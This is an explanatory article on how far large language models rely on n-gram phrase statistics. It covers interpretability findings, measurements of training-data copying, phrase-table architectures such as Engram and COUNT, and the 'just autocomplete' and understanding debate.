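Correlations cannot show how a network arrives at its predictions. Any good predictor of English, even a perfect one, will correlate with n-gram counts, because "of" is common and "chips" often follows "fish and". In fact, Michaelov and colleagues' formula fitted almost as well with counts from a corpus that the network had not been trained on. Researchers have to examine networks' internal workings to find out whether they contain anything like a phrase table.

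Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained transformers for a part that predicts the next token from the current one alone. Without retraining the parameters, they trained a mask that sets some of them to zero so that the rest imitate a bigram model. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, a subnetwork with 0.17 percent of the non-embedding parameters had a correlation of 0.96 with the bigram model, compared with 0.63 for the full network. The best imitations needed about 10 million parameters, regardless of the full network's size.

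A search through a billion parameters might find a subset that imitates almost anything. Chang and Bergen even found bigram subnetworks in networks with random parameters, although these imitated the bigram table less well. Their more convincing test was to remove only the subnetwork, which left the network producing incoherent text that repeated a single common token. Removing the same number of random parameters from the same parts of the network had almost no effect.

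Most of the subnetwork is in the transformer's first layer, in the part that processes each position separately. There it helps turn the list of numbers for the current token into one closer to the list for the next token, which gives later layers a first guess to work on. The subnetwork is still present at the end of training, long after the full network's predictions have moved away from bigrams, but it then takes more parameters to reproduce the bigram table equally well. Some of those parameters may have acquired other functions.

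Other researchers have found individual neurons that respond to particular phrases. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examines which tokens and n-grams activate each neuron in the lower half of a network. It reports that in the largest models, a substantial share of neurons have at least 95 percent of their activity explained by between one and five tokens. Larger models have more of these specialised neurons, even though their overall predictions are less like those of short n-grams. A bigger network evidently has room both to store phrases and to make better use of the rest of the context.

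A network's knowledge of phrases can also depend on conditions that an n-gram table doesn't record. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) describes a neuron that detects German text and works with later neurons to complete German phrases. The same letters can need different continuations in different languages, as with "die," which is a verb in English and an article in German. Disabling the neuron raised the network's loss on German text by over 10 percent. The researchers found 229 neurons that detected German accurately, but disabling most of them made no noticeable difference.

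### Counting within the prompt

Transformers can use phrases from the prompt as well as phrases from the training text. If a prompt contains the made-up phrase "dax wug blick" and later "dax wug" again, a transformer can predict "blick", even though the phrase has a count of zero in the training text.

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, trained small transformers on invented languages to study how models learn a language from examples in the prompt. A program generated each language at random, with 4 to 18 symbols and rules for which symbols could follow which. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one language, and the transformer had to predict each next symbol. The test languages were new, so the transformer could learn their rules only from the prompt.

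The researchers found attention heads that together do the work of an n-gram model:

1. Heads in two early layers each look one position back. Together they add information about the two previous symbols to the list of numbers at every position.
2. A head in a later layer compares the two most recent symbols with the pairs recorded at earlier positions.
3. Where it finds a match, it directs attention to the symbol that came next. After "A B C … A B", it attends to "C".

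If the pair "A B" has occurred several times with different continuations, the head attends to all of them, so the network has the information to work out their frequencies. Akyürek and colleagues call this an n-gram head. It resembles the keyboard method that stores recent text and looks for matches, but the network learned it in training because it helped predict symbols.

The network's predictions supported this account. On Nguyen's scale from 0 to 1, a 12-layer transformer's predictions were 0.21 from those of a smoothed trigram model with counts from the prompt, and 0.36 from the true probabilities of the language. A small network that received only n-gram frequencies and learned how to weight them came closest, at 0.16. A two-layer transformer was closer to bigrams than to trigrams, probably because matching longer phrases takes more layers.

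These transformers had trained on only 2,500 prompts, which contained nothing but symbol strings. With enough training, transformers predicted the true probabilities better than the n-gram models. Earlier work on networks trained on real text had found heads of the same kind that match a single token. According to research that Michaelov and colleagues cite, such heads form only after a network has learned the n-grams in its training text.

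An n-gram head counts phrases, but it can do so with any symbols, including ones in combinations that never occurred before the prompt. Unlike a table of phrases from the training corpus, it carries out a procedure for finding and using new phrases. Saying that a model with such heads only follows phrase statistics can therefore be misleading.

### How much of the output is copied?

A language model could match phrase statistics closely without repeating any long passage, as Shannon's word-pair sample did. Researchers measure copying by searching the training text for runs of words that a model has generated. Whether they find a match depends mostly on the length of the run.

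Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, had the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia write without a prompt. They compared its output with its 334 billion tokens of training text, and did the same for Reddit posts and scientific papers that people had written after the corpus was collected. Among two-token runs, 8 percent of Pythia's and 5 percent of the human ones were new, meaning absent from the training text. Among ten-token runs, 93 percent of Pythia's and 98 percent of the human ones were new. Pythia therefore produced new short phrases at least as often as people did, but repeated long ones about three times as often (7 percent against 2).

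Larger versions of Pythia copied more, as did any version set to favour its most probable tokens more strongly. When Pythia always chose the most probable next token, only 69 percent of its ten-token runs were new. Any measurement of copying therefore depends on how a program picks words from the network's probabilities, since the same network can look original or derivative under different settings.

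Chatbots get extra training and answer requests, so they may behave differently. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta ordinary writing tasks. The companies do not publish their training text, so the researchers searched 10 terabytes of web pages. On average, 8 to 15 percent of a chatbot's text consisted of strings of at least 50 characters (about eight words) that also appeared in those pages. Explanatory writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing.

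Many of these strings are phrases that anyone might write, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". But the chatbots' overlap was nearly twice as high for news articles about events in their training period as for articles about later events, so some of the overlap must come from memory of particular texts. Human writers usually had less overlap, with a median of zero. Human film reviews averaged over 7 percent, but largely because of plagiarism. Of 135 reviews that consisted almost entirely of existing text, 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site.

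Long copies were rare. About 2.5 percent of the chatbots' texts contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000 characters.

More recent work can search the actual training text of some models. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that does this for the open OLMo models, with 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, used the same method to check 200,000 outputs from three open models against their training text. They counted outputs that contained an exact copy of at least 50 tokens:

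| What the model was given | Outputs with a copied run of 50 tokens or more |
| --- | --- |
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A new sentence similar to the training text | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The threshold has to be high because even the test sentences, which were not in the training text, shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average. The text that the models copied without a prompt was mostly software licences, code and other standard text. The 41.4 percent figure is for OLMo 3, which wrote many coding exercises. The 1.9 percent figure is for a model that wrote mostly in Danish but was compared with an English corpus.

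Repetition in the corpus does not explain all the copying. When one model, Comma, generated text without a prompt, 6.6 percent of its outputs contained a long run that occurs only once in its training text. None of the three models had the further training used to make a chatbot, and that training could make copying more or less common.

A stricter test is whether a model continues a particular document exactly as its author did. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes such a test on models trained with Portuguese web pages. In over 99 percent of 1,000 attempts per model, the continuation matched the original for at most six words. Barmina and colleagues also found that exact continuations were rare, at 1.0 to 2.2 percent for runs of 50 tokens. Most of the long copies they found came from documents other than the one in the prompt, so this kind of test misses them.

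Developers can train a model to copy less, and the effect again depends on phrase length. In *ParaPO* (2025), 16.8 percent of the 11-word runs in one model's creative writing also appeared in web text before such training, and 12.3 percent did afterward. The share for 5-word runs hardly changed, and it would be hard to write normal English without reusing phrases that short.

### The words on which an answer turns

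These figures are averages over many words, and most words are easy to predict. Suppose a chatbot writes a 50-word answer to a question about the capital of Texas, and phrase counts predict every word except "Austin". The agreement is 98 percent, but the one missed word is the answer to the question. The agreement would also be 98 percent if phrase counts predicted "Austin" and missed an "of".

Michaelov and colleagues' test words make this problem worse. To keep the comparison clean, they used only sentences with no capital letters after the first word, and only words that form a single token in every model. This excludes almost all names and many rare and technical words, which are the kinds of words that answer factual questions. The result is sound for ordinary words, but it doesn't show how well simple statistics would predict the rest.

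Small disagreements also add up. If Nguyen's best rules agree with the network on 79 percent of tokens, and the disagreements are spread evenly and independently, the chance of agreeing on ten tokens in a row is 0.79¹⁰, or about 9 percent. When a model generates text, each different choice also changes the context for every later one, so two predictors that agree on most words could soon produce different stories.

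Some evidence suggests that the unexplained part of the predictions is important. The three-number formula lost the most accuracy on the largest Pythia models late in training, when these models also began to outscore the smaller ones on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. This timing doesn't prove that one change caused the other, but it is what one would expect if the tests depend on something that word frequency, 5-grams and similarity do not measure.

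*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) looks at where copied words occur in a model's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched OLMo 2's training text, 86 percent were in the reasoning the model wrote first, 12 percent in its explanation, and only about 1 percent in the decision. This fits the idea that stock phrases surround a judgement more than they supply it. But a decision may be only a word or two long, so it would contain few of the copied tokens even if copying were equally common in all three parts.

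A better test scores only the decisive word. The pairs of sentences that differ in one verb do this for grammar. Both verbs are usually common words, so the choice between them would hardly affect an average score over a whole text, but scores on these pairs clearly separated GPT-2 from the 5-gram model.

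## What do phrase tables add inside a large language model?

A neural network normally has to store common phrases in the same parameters it uses for everything else. The small subnetworks that imitate a bigram table are one sign of this. In 2026 several groups gave networks a separate table for looking up fixed phrases, to free more of the networks' own parameters for other work. These experiments also test which parts of language a model can look up and which it has to compute.

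### How Engram looks up a phrase

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe Engram, a phrase table that researchers at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek built into a transformer. At every position in the text, the model does the following:

1. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 percent.
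2. It takes the last two tokens as one phrase and the last three as another.
3. It converts each phrase into eight row numbers, using eight hash functions. A hash function is fixed arithmetic that turns any input into a number within a given range.
4. It fetches the 16 rows, each from its own table, and joins them into one long list of numbers.
5. It compares this list with the list at the current position, which already contains information from the wider context, and computes a gate between 0 and 1.
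6. It multiplies the fetched information by the gate and adds the result to the list at the current position.

Hashing is necessary because there are far too many possible three-token phrases to give each its own row. Different phrases therefore share rows, but two that share a row in one table rarely share one in all eight, so their joined lists usually still differ.

The gate is

gate = σ(h · k / √d)

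where h is the list at the current position, k is a list computed from the fetched rows, and d is their length. The model first rescales h and k to a standard size. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the last two tokens are "fish and". In a sentence about ordering lunch, the comparison might give a score of 2 and a gate of 0.88. In "she cleaned the fish and", it might give −3 and a gate of 0.05, which shuts out almost everything the table supplies. (These scores are invented.)

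A trigram table's entry for "fish and" gives the probability of each next word, such as 2/3 for "chips" and 1/3 for "rice". Engram's rows contain learned values instead of counts. These values start out uninformative, and back-propagation adjusts them along with the rest of the network, so a row can store any information that helps later layers. A row for "Milky Way" could store something about galaxies that only becomes useful several sentences later.

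Engram also needs no backoff, since every phrase leads to some rows, even one that never occurred in training. But this doesn't solve the problem of "haddock and", because the hash function gives it row numbers unrelated to those of "fish and". The rows for the new phrase contain values learned from other phrases, so the network still has to identify haddock as a fish, and the gate has to keep out the irrelevant rows.

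### How much of the model should be a table?

Cheng and colleagues' models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so the rest add capacity without adding computation. Table rows have the same advantage, because the model reads only 16 at a time however many there are. A designer with a fixed number of these spare parameters therefore has to choose how to divide them between experts and table rows.

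Cheng and colleagues trained models with about 5.7 billion and 9.9 billion parameters, varying only how the spare parameters were divided between the table and the experts. At both sizes, giving the table 20 to 25 percent of them worked best. In the larger models this lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109, a reduction of about 1.4 percent in perplexity. The advantage was gone when the table had around 60 percent, and with still more the models did worse than with experts alone. A table can evidently replace only a limited part of what the experts do.

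In tests on a 12-layer model, a single phrase table worked best in the second layer. By then, one round of attention has given the gate some context, but the network has not yet done much of the computation that the table can save. Storing four-token phrases as well made the model slightly worse, probably because they took table rows from shorter, more common phrases.

For the main comparison, the researchers trained two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 selectable experts per layer, and the other had 55 and a 5.7-billion-parameter table.

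| Test | Subject | Experts only | With table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PopQA | facts about little-known people and things | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA | trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| BBH | varied reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| HumanEval | programming | 37.8 | 40.8 |
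| CCPM | classical Chinese poetry | 79.6 | 87.1 |

The large gain on poetry makes sense because classical verse is full of set expressions. It is more surprising that the two trivia tests improved least while reasoning improved by 5 points, since a store of phrases should help most with facts.

Cheng and colleagues think the table helps because it saves the network several layers of work. They cite an earlier study of how a transformer without a table processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last token, the model's first layers represent only Wales, the country. The model represents a royal title by the fourth layer, and Diana only in the sixth. A model that can look up "Princess of Wales" could skip some of these steps and use the later layers for something else.

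Two measurements fit this account. The early layers of the model with the table were closer to its final predictions than those of the model without one, and its fifth layer resembled roughly the other model's twelfth. The table also seems to free attention for distant text. When versions with the same loss had to retrieve several facts planted in long documents, the model with the table scored 97.0 and the other model scored 84.2. These results don't prove that the saved layers cause the better reasoning scores, but if they do, that would explain why a table of two- and three-token phrases helps with problems that can't be solved by looking up a phrase.

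### What happens when the table is switched off

The researchers also set the table's output to zero in the finished model and left everything else unchanged. The model kept 81 to 93 percent of its original scores on reading tests, where the answer is in the prompt, but only 29 to 44 percent on factual tests, with the largest drop on TriviaQA.

This seems to conflict with the small gains on trivia. The complete model scored 50.7 on TriviaQA and would score about 15 with the table off, but a model that never had a table scored 48.8. These results make sense if a network trained without a table stores in its own parameters most of the facts that would otherwise be stored in the table. Switching the table off therefore shows where the facts are stored, but doesn't measure how many the table adds. Some of the drop may also come from the sudden change, since the network had never trained without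 the table's output.

The same thing happens in a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, into which DeepSeek (2026) built Engram. The model has 552 billion ordinary parameters and another 196 billion in tables for phrases of two, three and four tokens. The tables make up 26 percent of the total, close to the share that worked best in the small experiments. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that zeroing the tables lowered the model's PopQA score from 52.4 to about 15.6. The model still gave well-formed answers, but with the wrong facts in them.

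They also measured how far the gate opened on the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?" It was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". When they compressed the table to about one bit per number, the model named Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess.

Across 4,000 such questions, the table had the most effect on rare phrases. Chen and colleagues counted how often phrases occurred in a sample of 115 million tokens. In one of the model's two tables, rows used more than 1,000 times in the sample accounted for 32 percent of the two-token lookups but only 3.8 percent of the estimated effect. Rows never used in the sample accounted for 14 percent of the lookups and 23 percent of the effect.

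By contrast, an n-gram model's counts are most reliable for common phrases and nearly useless for rare ones. Presumably the network sees common phrases often enough to learn them without a phrase table. A rare name is harder to fit into shared parameters, and it is also arbitrary, since nothing about the word "Pianoplayers" implies Burgess. Similarly, counting beat neural networks in the artificial languages when the continuations had no pattern to learn.

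Context matters even for a common phrase. The measured gate strength for "a good" was 57 times as high in a sentence about the key to a good holiday as in one containing "there is a good and clear reason".

### Does the table beat more experts?

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has a phrase table, with 51 billion parameters in addition to the 125 billion in the rest of the model. Tables appeal to companies partly because they are cheap to run. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can keep the rows in ordinary memory and fetch them in advance, instead of storing them on expensive AI chips. When Cheng and colleagues attached a 100-billion-parameter table this way, the model ran at most 2.8 percent slower.

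Qwen (2026) repeated the experiment, dividing a fixed number of parameters between the experts and the table. The loss was again lowest with about a quarter of the parameters in the table, at 1.197 against 1.202 with experts alone. But the test scores did not clearly improve. Scores fell from 68.3 to 67.7 on MMLU and from 74.8 to 73.7 on a set of school arithmetic problems, while a few other scores rose by similar amounts.

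An independent comparison supports Cheng and colleagues, but the gain was small. In *Lngram*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared models with 2 billion parameters, and Engram raised the average score over five tests by about 0.8 points. The model with Engram also used slightly more parameters for each token.

The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues trained on about 70 tokens per active parameter, Zheng and colleagues on about 80, and Qwen on 300. With more training, the experts may learn the phrases without a phrase table. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

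Adding a table without removing any experts gave clearer gains. Qwen measured the table by its number of entries compared with the ordinary vocabulary of 250,000 tokens:

| Size of table | Loss | MMLU | School arithmetic | Chinese exams (C-Eval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No table | 1.585 | 62.8 | 59.2 | 66.9 |
| 20 times | 1.553 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| 50 times | 1.541 | 64.7 | 64.0 | 72.1 |
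| 100 times | 1.534 | 64.7 | 63.1 | 73.8 |
| 200 times | 1.526 | 64.9 | 63.0 | 74.9 |

The loss kept falling as the table grew, but arithmetic scores were highest with the smallest table and MMLU scores soon levelled off. Only scores on the Chinese tests kept improving. A larger table makes more of the text predictable, but beyond some point most of these tests evidently don't depend on the extra predictions.

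Zheng and colleagues' Lngram finds rows by looking up runs of two or three symbols instead of tokens. The network computes these symbols from its own list of numbers at each position. In principle, "haddock" and "fish" could then share some symbols and lead to some of the same rows, much as word classes let similar words share counts. The new lookup method raised the average by another 0.6 points over Engram.

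### Feeding real counts to a network

COUNT, from October 2026, is closer to a traditional n-gram model. Magnusson and colleagues counted runs of up to six tokens in a corpus of roughly 6 trillion tokens and scored the possible next tokens with stupid backoff. At each position, the model looks up contexts of one to six tokens and takes the eight highest-scoring continuations of each.

The network can't use these scores directly, so COUNT translates them into its own terms. A transformer already has a list of numbers for each word, which it uses at the last layer to score that word as the next one. COUNT multiplies each candidate's list by the candidate's score and adds up the results. With the four-sentence corpus, the context "fish and" would give

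2/3 × (list for "chips") + 1/3 × (list for "rice")

The model averages these sums over the context lengths and adds the result to the embedding of the current token, so the network starts with a rough prediction that it can revise in every layer. Mixing the count-based probabilities into the network's final output, as earlier systems did, helped less. At that stage the network can no longer correct a bad prediction.

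Magnusson and colleagues trained networks with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. A standard transformer would have needed 46 to 89 percent more computation to match their loss. The advantage was smaller on the text of correct answers to 74 sets of test questions, where a standard transformer would have needed 6 to 56 percent more computation.

The phrase table needs a lot of memory. Networks with 370 million parameters or more used a table of 797 gigabytes, over 200 times the size of the largest network, even though it left out every context that occurred fewer than 265 times. However, the table can stay in ordinary memory, and training kept at least 93 percent of its normal speed. After training, the researchers could also replace the table with one less than a tenth as large and still do better than the standard transformer.

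The comparison uses equal computation but different amounts of text. The largest network trained on at most about 51 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the corpus used for the counts, so some of the gain may come from text outside the network's training data. A model trained on the whole corpus would not benefit from this extra text, so the percentages may not apply to the largest models.

Because the table contains ordinary counts, people can read, correct or replace it without retraining the network. Magnusson and colleagues tested this with tables from mathematical, biomedical and legal text. They interpolated the specialist table's scores with those of a general table, weighting the specialist table at 25 percent and the general one at 75 percent.

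Loss on test questions fell in all three fields. Accuracy rose on average in mathematics and law but was mixed in biomedicine. The researchers tried several weights and reported the one at which loss fell in every field, which makes the result look somewhat better. Still, new phrase counts alone made a trained network better at predicting specialist text. Engram's rows are harder to swap because they work only with the network they were trained with.

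### How much network does a table replace?

Comparisons of this kind can also mislead if both models train with the same settings, because the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the parameters, may suit one model better than the other. When Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, searched for the best rate separately for models with and without a table, the table's measured benefit fell by 34 to 54 percent. COUNT used one training recipe for both, so its figures may be too high for this reason as well.

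Kocur used Chorus, a relative of Engram that stores two- and three-token phrases, and trained on Polish texts printed before 1918. He gave each network about as many extra parameters as it already had, then worked out how large a plain network would have to be to reach the same loss:

| Size of network | Equivalent plain network | Network parameters replaced by each added parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
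| 16 million | 1.34 times as large | 0.31 |
| 47 million | 1.29 times | 0.27 |
| 107 million | 1.20 times | 0.19 |
| 204 million | 1.18 times | 0.17 |
| 349 million | 1.16 times | 0.14 |

Doubling the parameters by adding a table was thus equivalent to enlarging the network by at most a third, and by about a sixth at the largest size. Very large tables did not make up for a small network. A 47-million-parameter network with a table that brought the total to 1.07 billion still had a higher loss than a plain 107-million-parameter network.

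Phrases account for only part of the benefit. Chorus also adds a table for single tokens and some gates, and in the 47-million-parameter network these alone gave about a quarter of the improvement.

Kocur's networks are small, the corpus is unusual, and a plain network uses all its parameters on every token. Engram's rows are compared with experts that are idle most of the time, so each row needs to contribute less to match them. The benefit in Kocur's tests shrank as the networks grew, probably because larger networks learn more of the phrases by themselves. The larger networks also had less text per parameter, which could explain some of the decline, but the larger network still gained less when Kocur compared networks with similar amounts of text per parameter.

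A network with an equal-sized table still trained 3 to 11 percent faster than the plain network that matched its loss, because looking up a row takes less computation than passing a token through more layers.

### Drafting tokens for a larger model

An n-gram model can also speed up a large language model without being built into it. The large model normally needs one pass through all its layers for each new token, but it can check several proposed tokens in a single pass. An n-gram model takes little compute to run, so it can draft the next few tokens. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one with its own, and the drafting starts again. With the right acceptance rule, bad drafts waste time but do not change the quality of the text.

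The simplest drafter searches the text so far for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and proposes whatever followed them there. This works well when someone asks for small changes to a long document, because most of the output repeats the input. It is much less useful for new text, where long matches are rare.

Qwen and DeepSeek use small neural networks as drafters instead. Qwen's drafter proposes four tokens at a time, and each check by the large model yields an average of 4.07 tokens across five sets of prompts. This figure evidently includes the token that the large model supplies, so the large model accepts about three of the four drafted tokens. The average was 3.47 for conversation and 4.30 for competition mathematics, whose worked solutions contain more predictable steps.

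DeepSeek's drafter proposes five tokens at once. A small component called a Markov head then accounts for how these tokens depend on one another, which parallel prediction alone would miss. The drafter also estimates how likely the large model is to accept each token, and the system uses these estimates to decide how many to send to the large model for checking.

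## Are large language models "just autocomplete"?

People who call a large language model "just autocomplete" may mean that it only outputs the next token, that it learned only by predicting text, or that it works by looking up stored phrases. The first claim is true. The second was true of early models but leaves out part of how companies train current ones. The third is mostly false, but most of the dispute is about whether models understand language, and a model could work quite differently from a phrase table and still not understand it.

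### Output, training and mechanism

A chatbot writes an essay by choosing a token, adding it to the context and choosing another. This puts almost no limit on what the essay can contain, because the chain rule expresses the probability of any text as a product of next-word probabilities. Any way of writing can therefore, in principle, take the form of next-word prediction, and what a program can write depends on how it computes the probabilities.

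The claim about training is accurate for the first and longest stage, which adjusts the network's parameters to make the actual next token in the corpus more probable. Companies then train chatbots by reward. The model generates whole answers, people or programs score them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose ten sentences in a corpus name the capital of Australia, and eight of them wrongly say Sydney. A model that has only to predict this text does best by giving "Sydney" a probability of 0.8 and "Canberra" 0.2. Now suppose an answer of "Canberra" earns a reward of 1 and "Sydney" earns 0, so the average reward is 0.2. In a simple form of reward training, the score that softmax turns into a probability changes by

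step size × P(answer) × (reward − average reward)

With a step size of 1, the score for "Canberra" rises by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the score for "Sydney" falls by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The probability of "Canberra" goes from 0.20 to about 0.26, and further steps push it towards 1, although "Sydney" still follows this context more often in the corpus. After reward training, a network's probabilities no longer estimate how often a word follows a context in some body of text, as an n-gram model's do.

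Reward training still depends on the first stage, because a model can earn a reward only for answers it sometimes gives. Hinton compared language models with Go programs in a lecture in Hobart, Australia, which Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) summarises. Early Go programs imitated expert players and could not surpass them, but later ones improved by playing against themselves. In January 2026 he placed language models at the stage of imitating experts, but thought they were beginning to go further by reasoning from what they had learned and correcting contradictions.

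Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the task a network trains on tells us little about how it performs the task. The evidence from inside networks is mostly against the idea that they rely on stored phrases. Embeddings let a network use what it learned about "fish" to predict what follows "haddock", and Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes selected a rhyme before writing the line that led to it. Word and phrase frequencies can explain up to 98 percent of the variance in a network's predictions, but this finding doesn't show how the network makes them.

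Large language models can reproduce some passages word for word, and DeepSeek has built a phrase table into one of its largest models. But these models mostly predict text in other ways.

### Hinton's case for understanding

Hinton thinks the word "autocomplete" misleads people because they remember how it used to work. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2024, as Buntz reports, he argued roughly as follows:

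1. Old autocomplete stored combinations of words. After "fish and" it suggested "chips" because "fish and chips" had occurred many times.
2. Large language models do not store text and piece it together. They convert words into features, and the features interact to predict the features of the next word.
3. Converting words into features that interact in this way is what understanding is.

He made the same case in later lectures. The abstract for the University of Bristol's Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture, which he gave in June 2025, emphasises that his small network from the 1980s stored no sentences but could complete some it had not been trained on.

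The description of old autocomplete is right. The claim that language models store no text is right in the sense that their parameters contain no readable sentences, but a model that can write out a software licence exactly has in effect stored it. Hinton compares a model's memory to a person's, which he says generates memories instead of retrieving them. His example is John Dean, whose Watergate testimony described meetings that never took place, though he was apparently trying to tell the truth. The comparison fits a chatbot that invents a plausible reference better than one that copies fifty tokens exactly.

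The last step, from interacting features to understanding, depends on what "understanding" means. In Hobart, Hinton defined understanding a sentence as "associating mutually compatible feature vectors with the words". He asked the audience to imagine words as building blocks with thousands of dimensions, which change shape until they fit their neighbours. He gave the example "She scrummed him with the frying pan". The verb is unfamiliar, but the words around it show that she probably hit him.

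This is a good account of how context fixes the sense of a word, and attention in a transformer does something similar. If it is also a definition of understanding, then language models understand. So does the 1.4-megabyte network that Google put in its phone keyboard, which also turned words into lists of numbers and combined them to predict the next word. Hinton could accept this and say that understanding comes in degrees, but someone who finds it absurd will want a stricter definition.

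Hinton supports his definition with a claim about people. In one psychological theory, a word's meaning is a set of features, so "lion" and "tiger" are similar because both animals are large, feline and carnivorous. In a rival theory, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Hinton's network combined the two by learning features that predict which words go together. He introduced it as a theory of how people learn what words mean, and he now calls large language models the best available model of how people understand language. If he is right about people, it would be arbitrary to say that people understand language and the models do not. His argument therefore depends on a claim in psychology, which the difference between old and new autocomplete doesn't support.

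### Does good prediction require understanding?

Hinton has also argued that a system has to understand what people are saying to be really good at predicting the next word, and that training it to predict well therefore forces it to understand.

The statistician Andrew Gelman disagrees with Hinton, because he often responds well without much understanding himself. His *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023) describes research meetings in which a colleague's problem reminds him of something he has thought about before, and he says whatever comes to mind. These shallow responses are often useful, sometimes more so than tackling the problem directly, because his colleagues have already tried that. At other times he has to stop and work through the logic. He compares the two to jogging, which he can do while thinking about other things, and running, which takes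 concentration.

Gelman thinks Hinton is mistaken about people. If Hinton is always concentrating, he may not recognise shallow association as a separate kind of thinking, and so may credit a chatbot with concentrated thought. Gelman does not use "autocomplete" as an insult, and he says he is not arguing that machines can't think.

A reader commenting on the post points out that Hinton gives no reason why predicting well should require understanding. Someone who assumes that ChatGPT doesn't understand could just as easily conclude, from how well it predicts, that prediction doesn't require understanding. Neither argument can persuade anyone who rejects its starting assumption.

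Gelman's colleague Bob Carpenter defended Hinton in the comments. He argued that to reply sensibly in a conversation, a program has to keep track of who did what to whom and in what order, and that people usually call whatever does this a model of the world. Carpenter also doubted that the two kinds of thinking are separate. He cited a theory by the psychologist and computer scientist Herbert Simon that people first work through a chain of reasoning slowly and later use the result as a quick association.

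Gelman's evidence is how his own thinking feels, which may not be a reliable guide to how it works. But his example shows that a useful response can come from a shallow process, so a fluent answer is weak evidence of a deep one. Carpenter is right that some words can't be predicted without keeping track of what has happened in the text. Training pushes a network to represent such things, but only as far as they improve its predictions. In Beckmann and Queloz's example, a network would not learn to tell two famous bridges apart if doing so never helped it predict a token. Most tokens are easy to predict, so only a small share of the text pushes a network to represent anything difficult.

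### An octopus on the telegraph cable

The most influential argument against understanding is older than ChatGPT. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that no system can learn meaning from text alone. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They define meaning as a set of pairs,

M ⊆ E × I

where E contains the expressions of a language and I the things that people intend to communicate with them. "Open the window!" is an expression, and the speaker's wish to have a particular window opened is the intent. To understand an expression is to get from it to the intent. Intents are about something outside language, such as a window, a bank account or an imaginary world, and a corpus contains only the expressions.

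"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

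As long as A only wants to chat, the octopus may succeed. Suppose A describes how to build a coconut catapult and asks B to try it. The octopus has no idea what a coconut is, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to answer similar messages that way. A may well be satisfied, because people assume that whoever writes English means something by it, and A supplies the missing meaning. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here.

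Unlike old autocomplete, Bender and Koller's octopus can notice that certain words occur in similar contexts and use them interchangeably, so it might treat "coconut" much as it treats "mango". An embedding does the same for "haddock" and "fish". The octopus can also listen for as long as it likes. Bender and Koller object that, however well it used the word "coconut", it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. One can therefore accept everything Hinton says about features and still agree with them. By contrasting features with stored phrases, Hinton answers people who think that language models are big n-gram tables, but Bender and Koller never assumed that they were.

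The other famous image does include a claim about the mechanism. In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They described it as "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language from its training text "without any reference to meaning". Stitching pieces together is close to what Shannon did with his book. Hinton calls this picture of language models nonsense, and the evidence from inside networks supports him on the stitching. Whether the models lack meaning is a separate question, since a network could compute every word afresh and still do so without any reference to meaning.

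Public debates often conflate whether language models understand with whether they only mimic. Speakers at an event described in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* debated whether the models "really understand" or are "just mimicking training data". Bender argued that they do not understand. But the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment does neither, since it can compose new messages without knowing what they are about.

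### What the octopus can learn from pictures and tests

Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they gave GPT-2 the message about the bear and the sticks, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice in such cases, so the story has turned out to be a poor forecast of what language models would be able to do.

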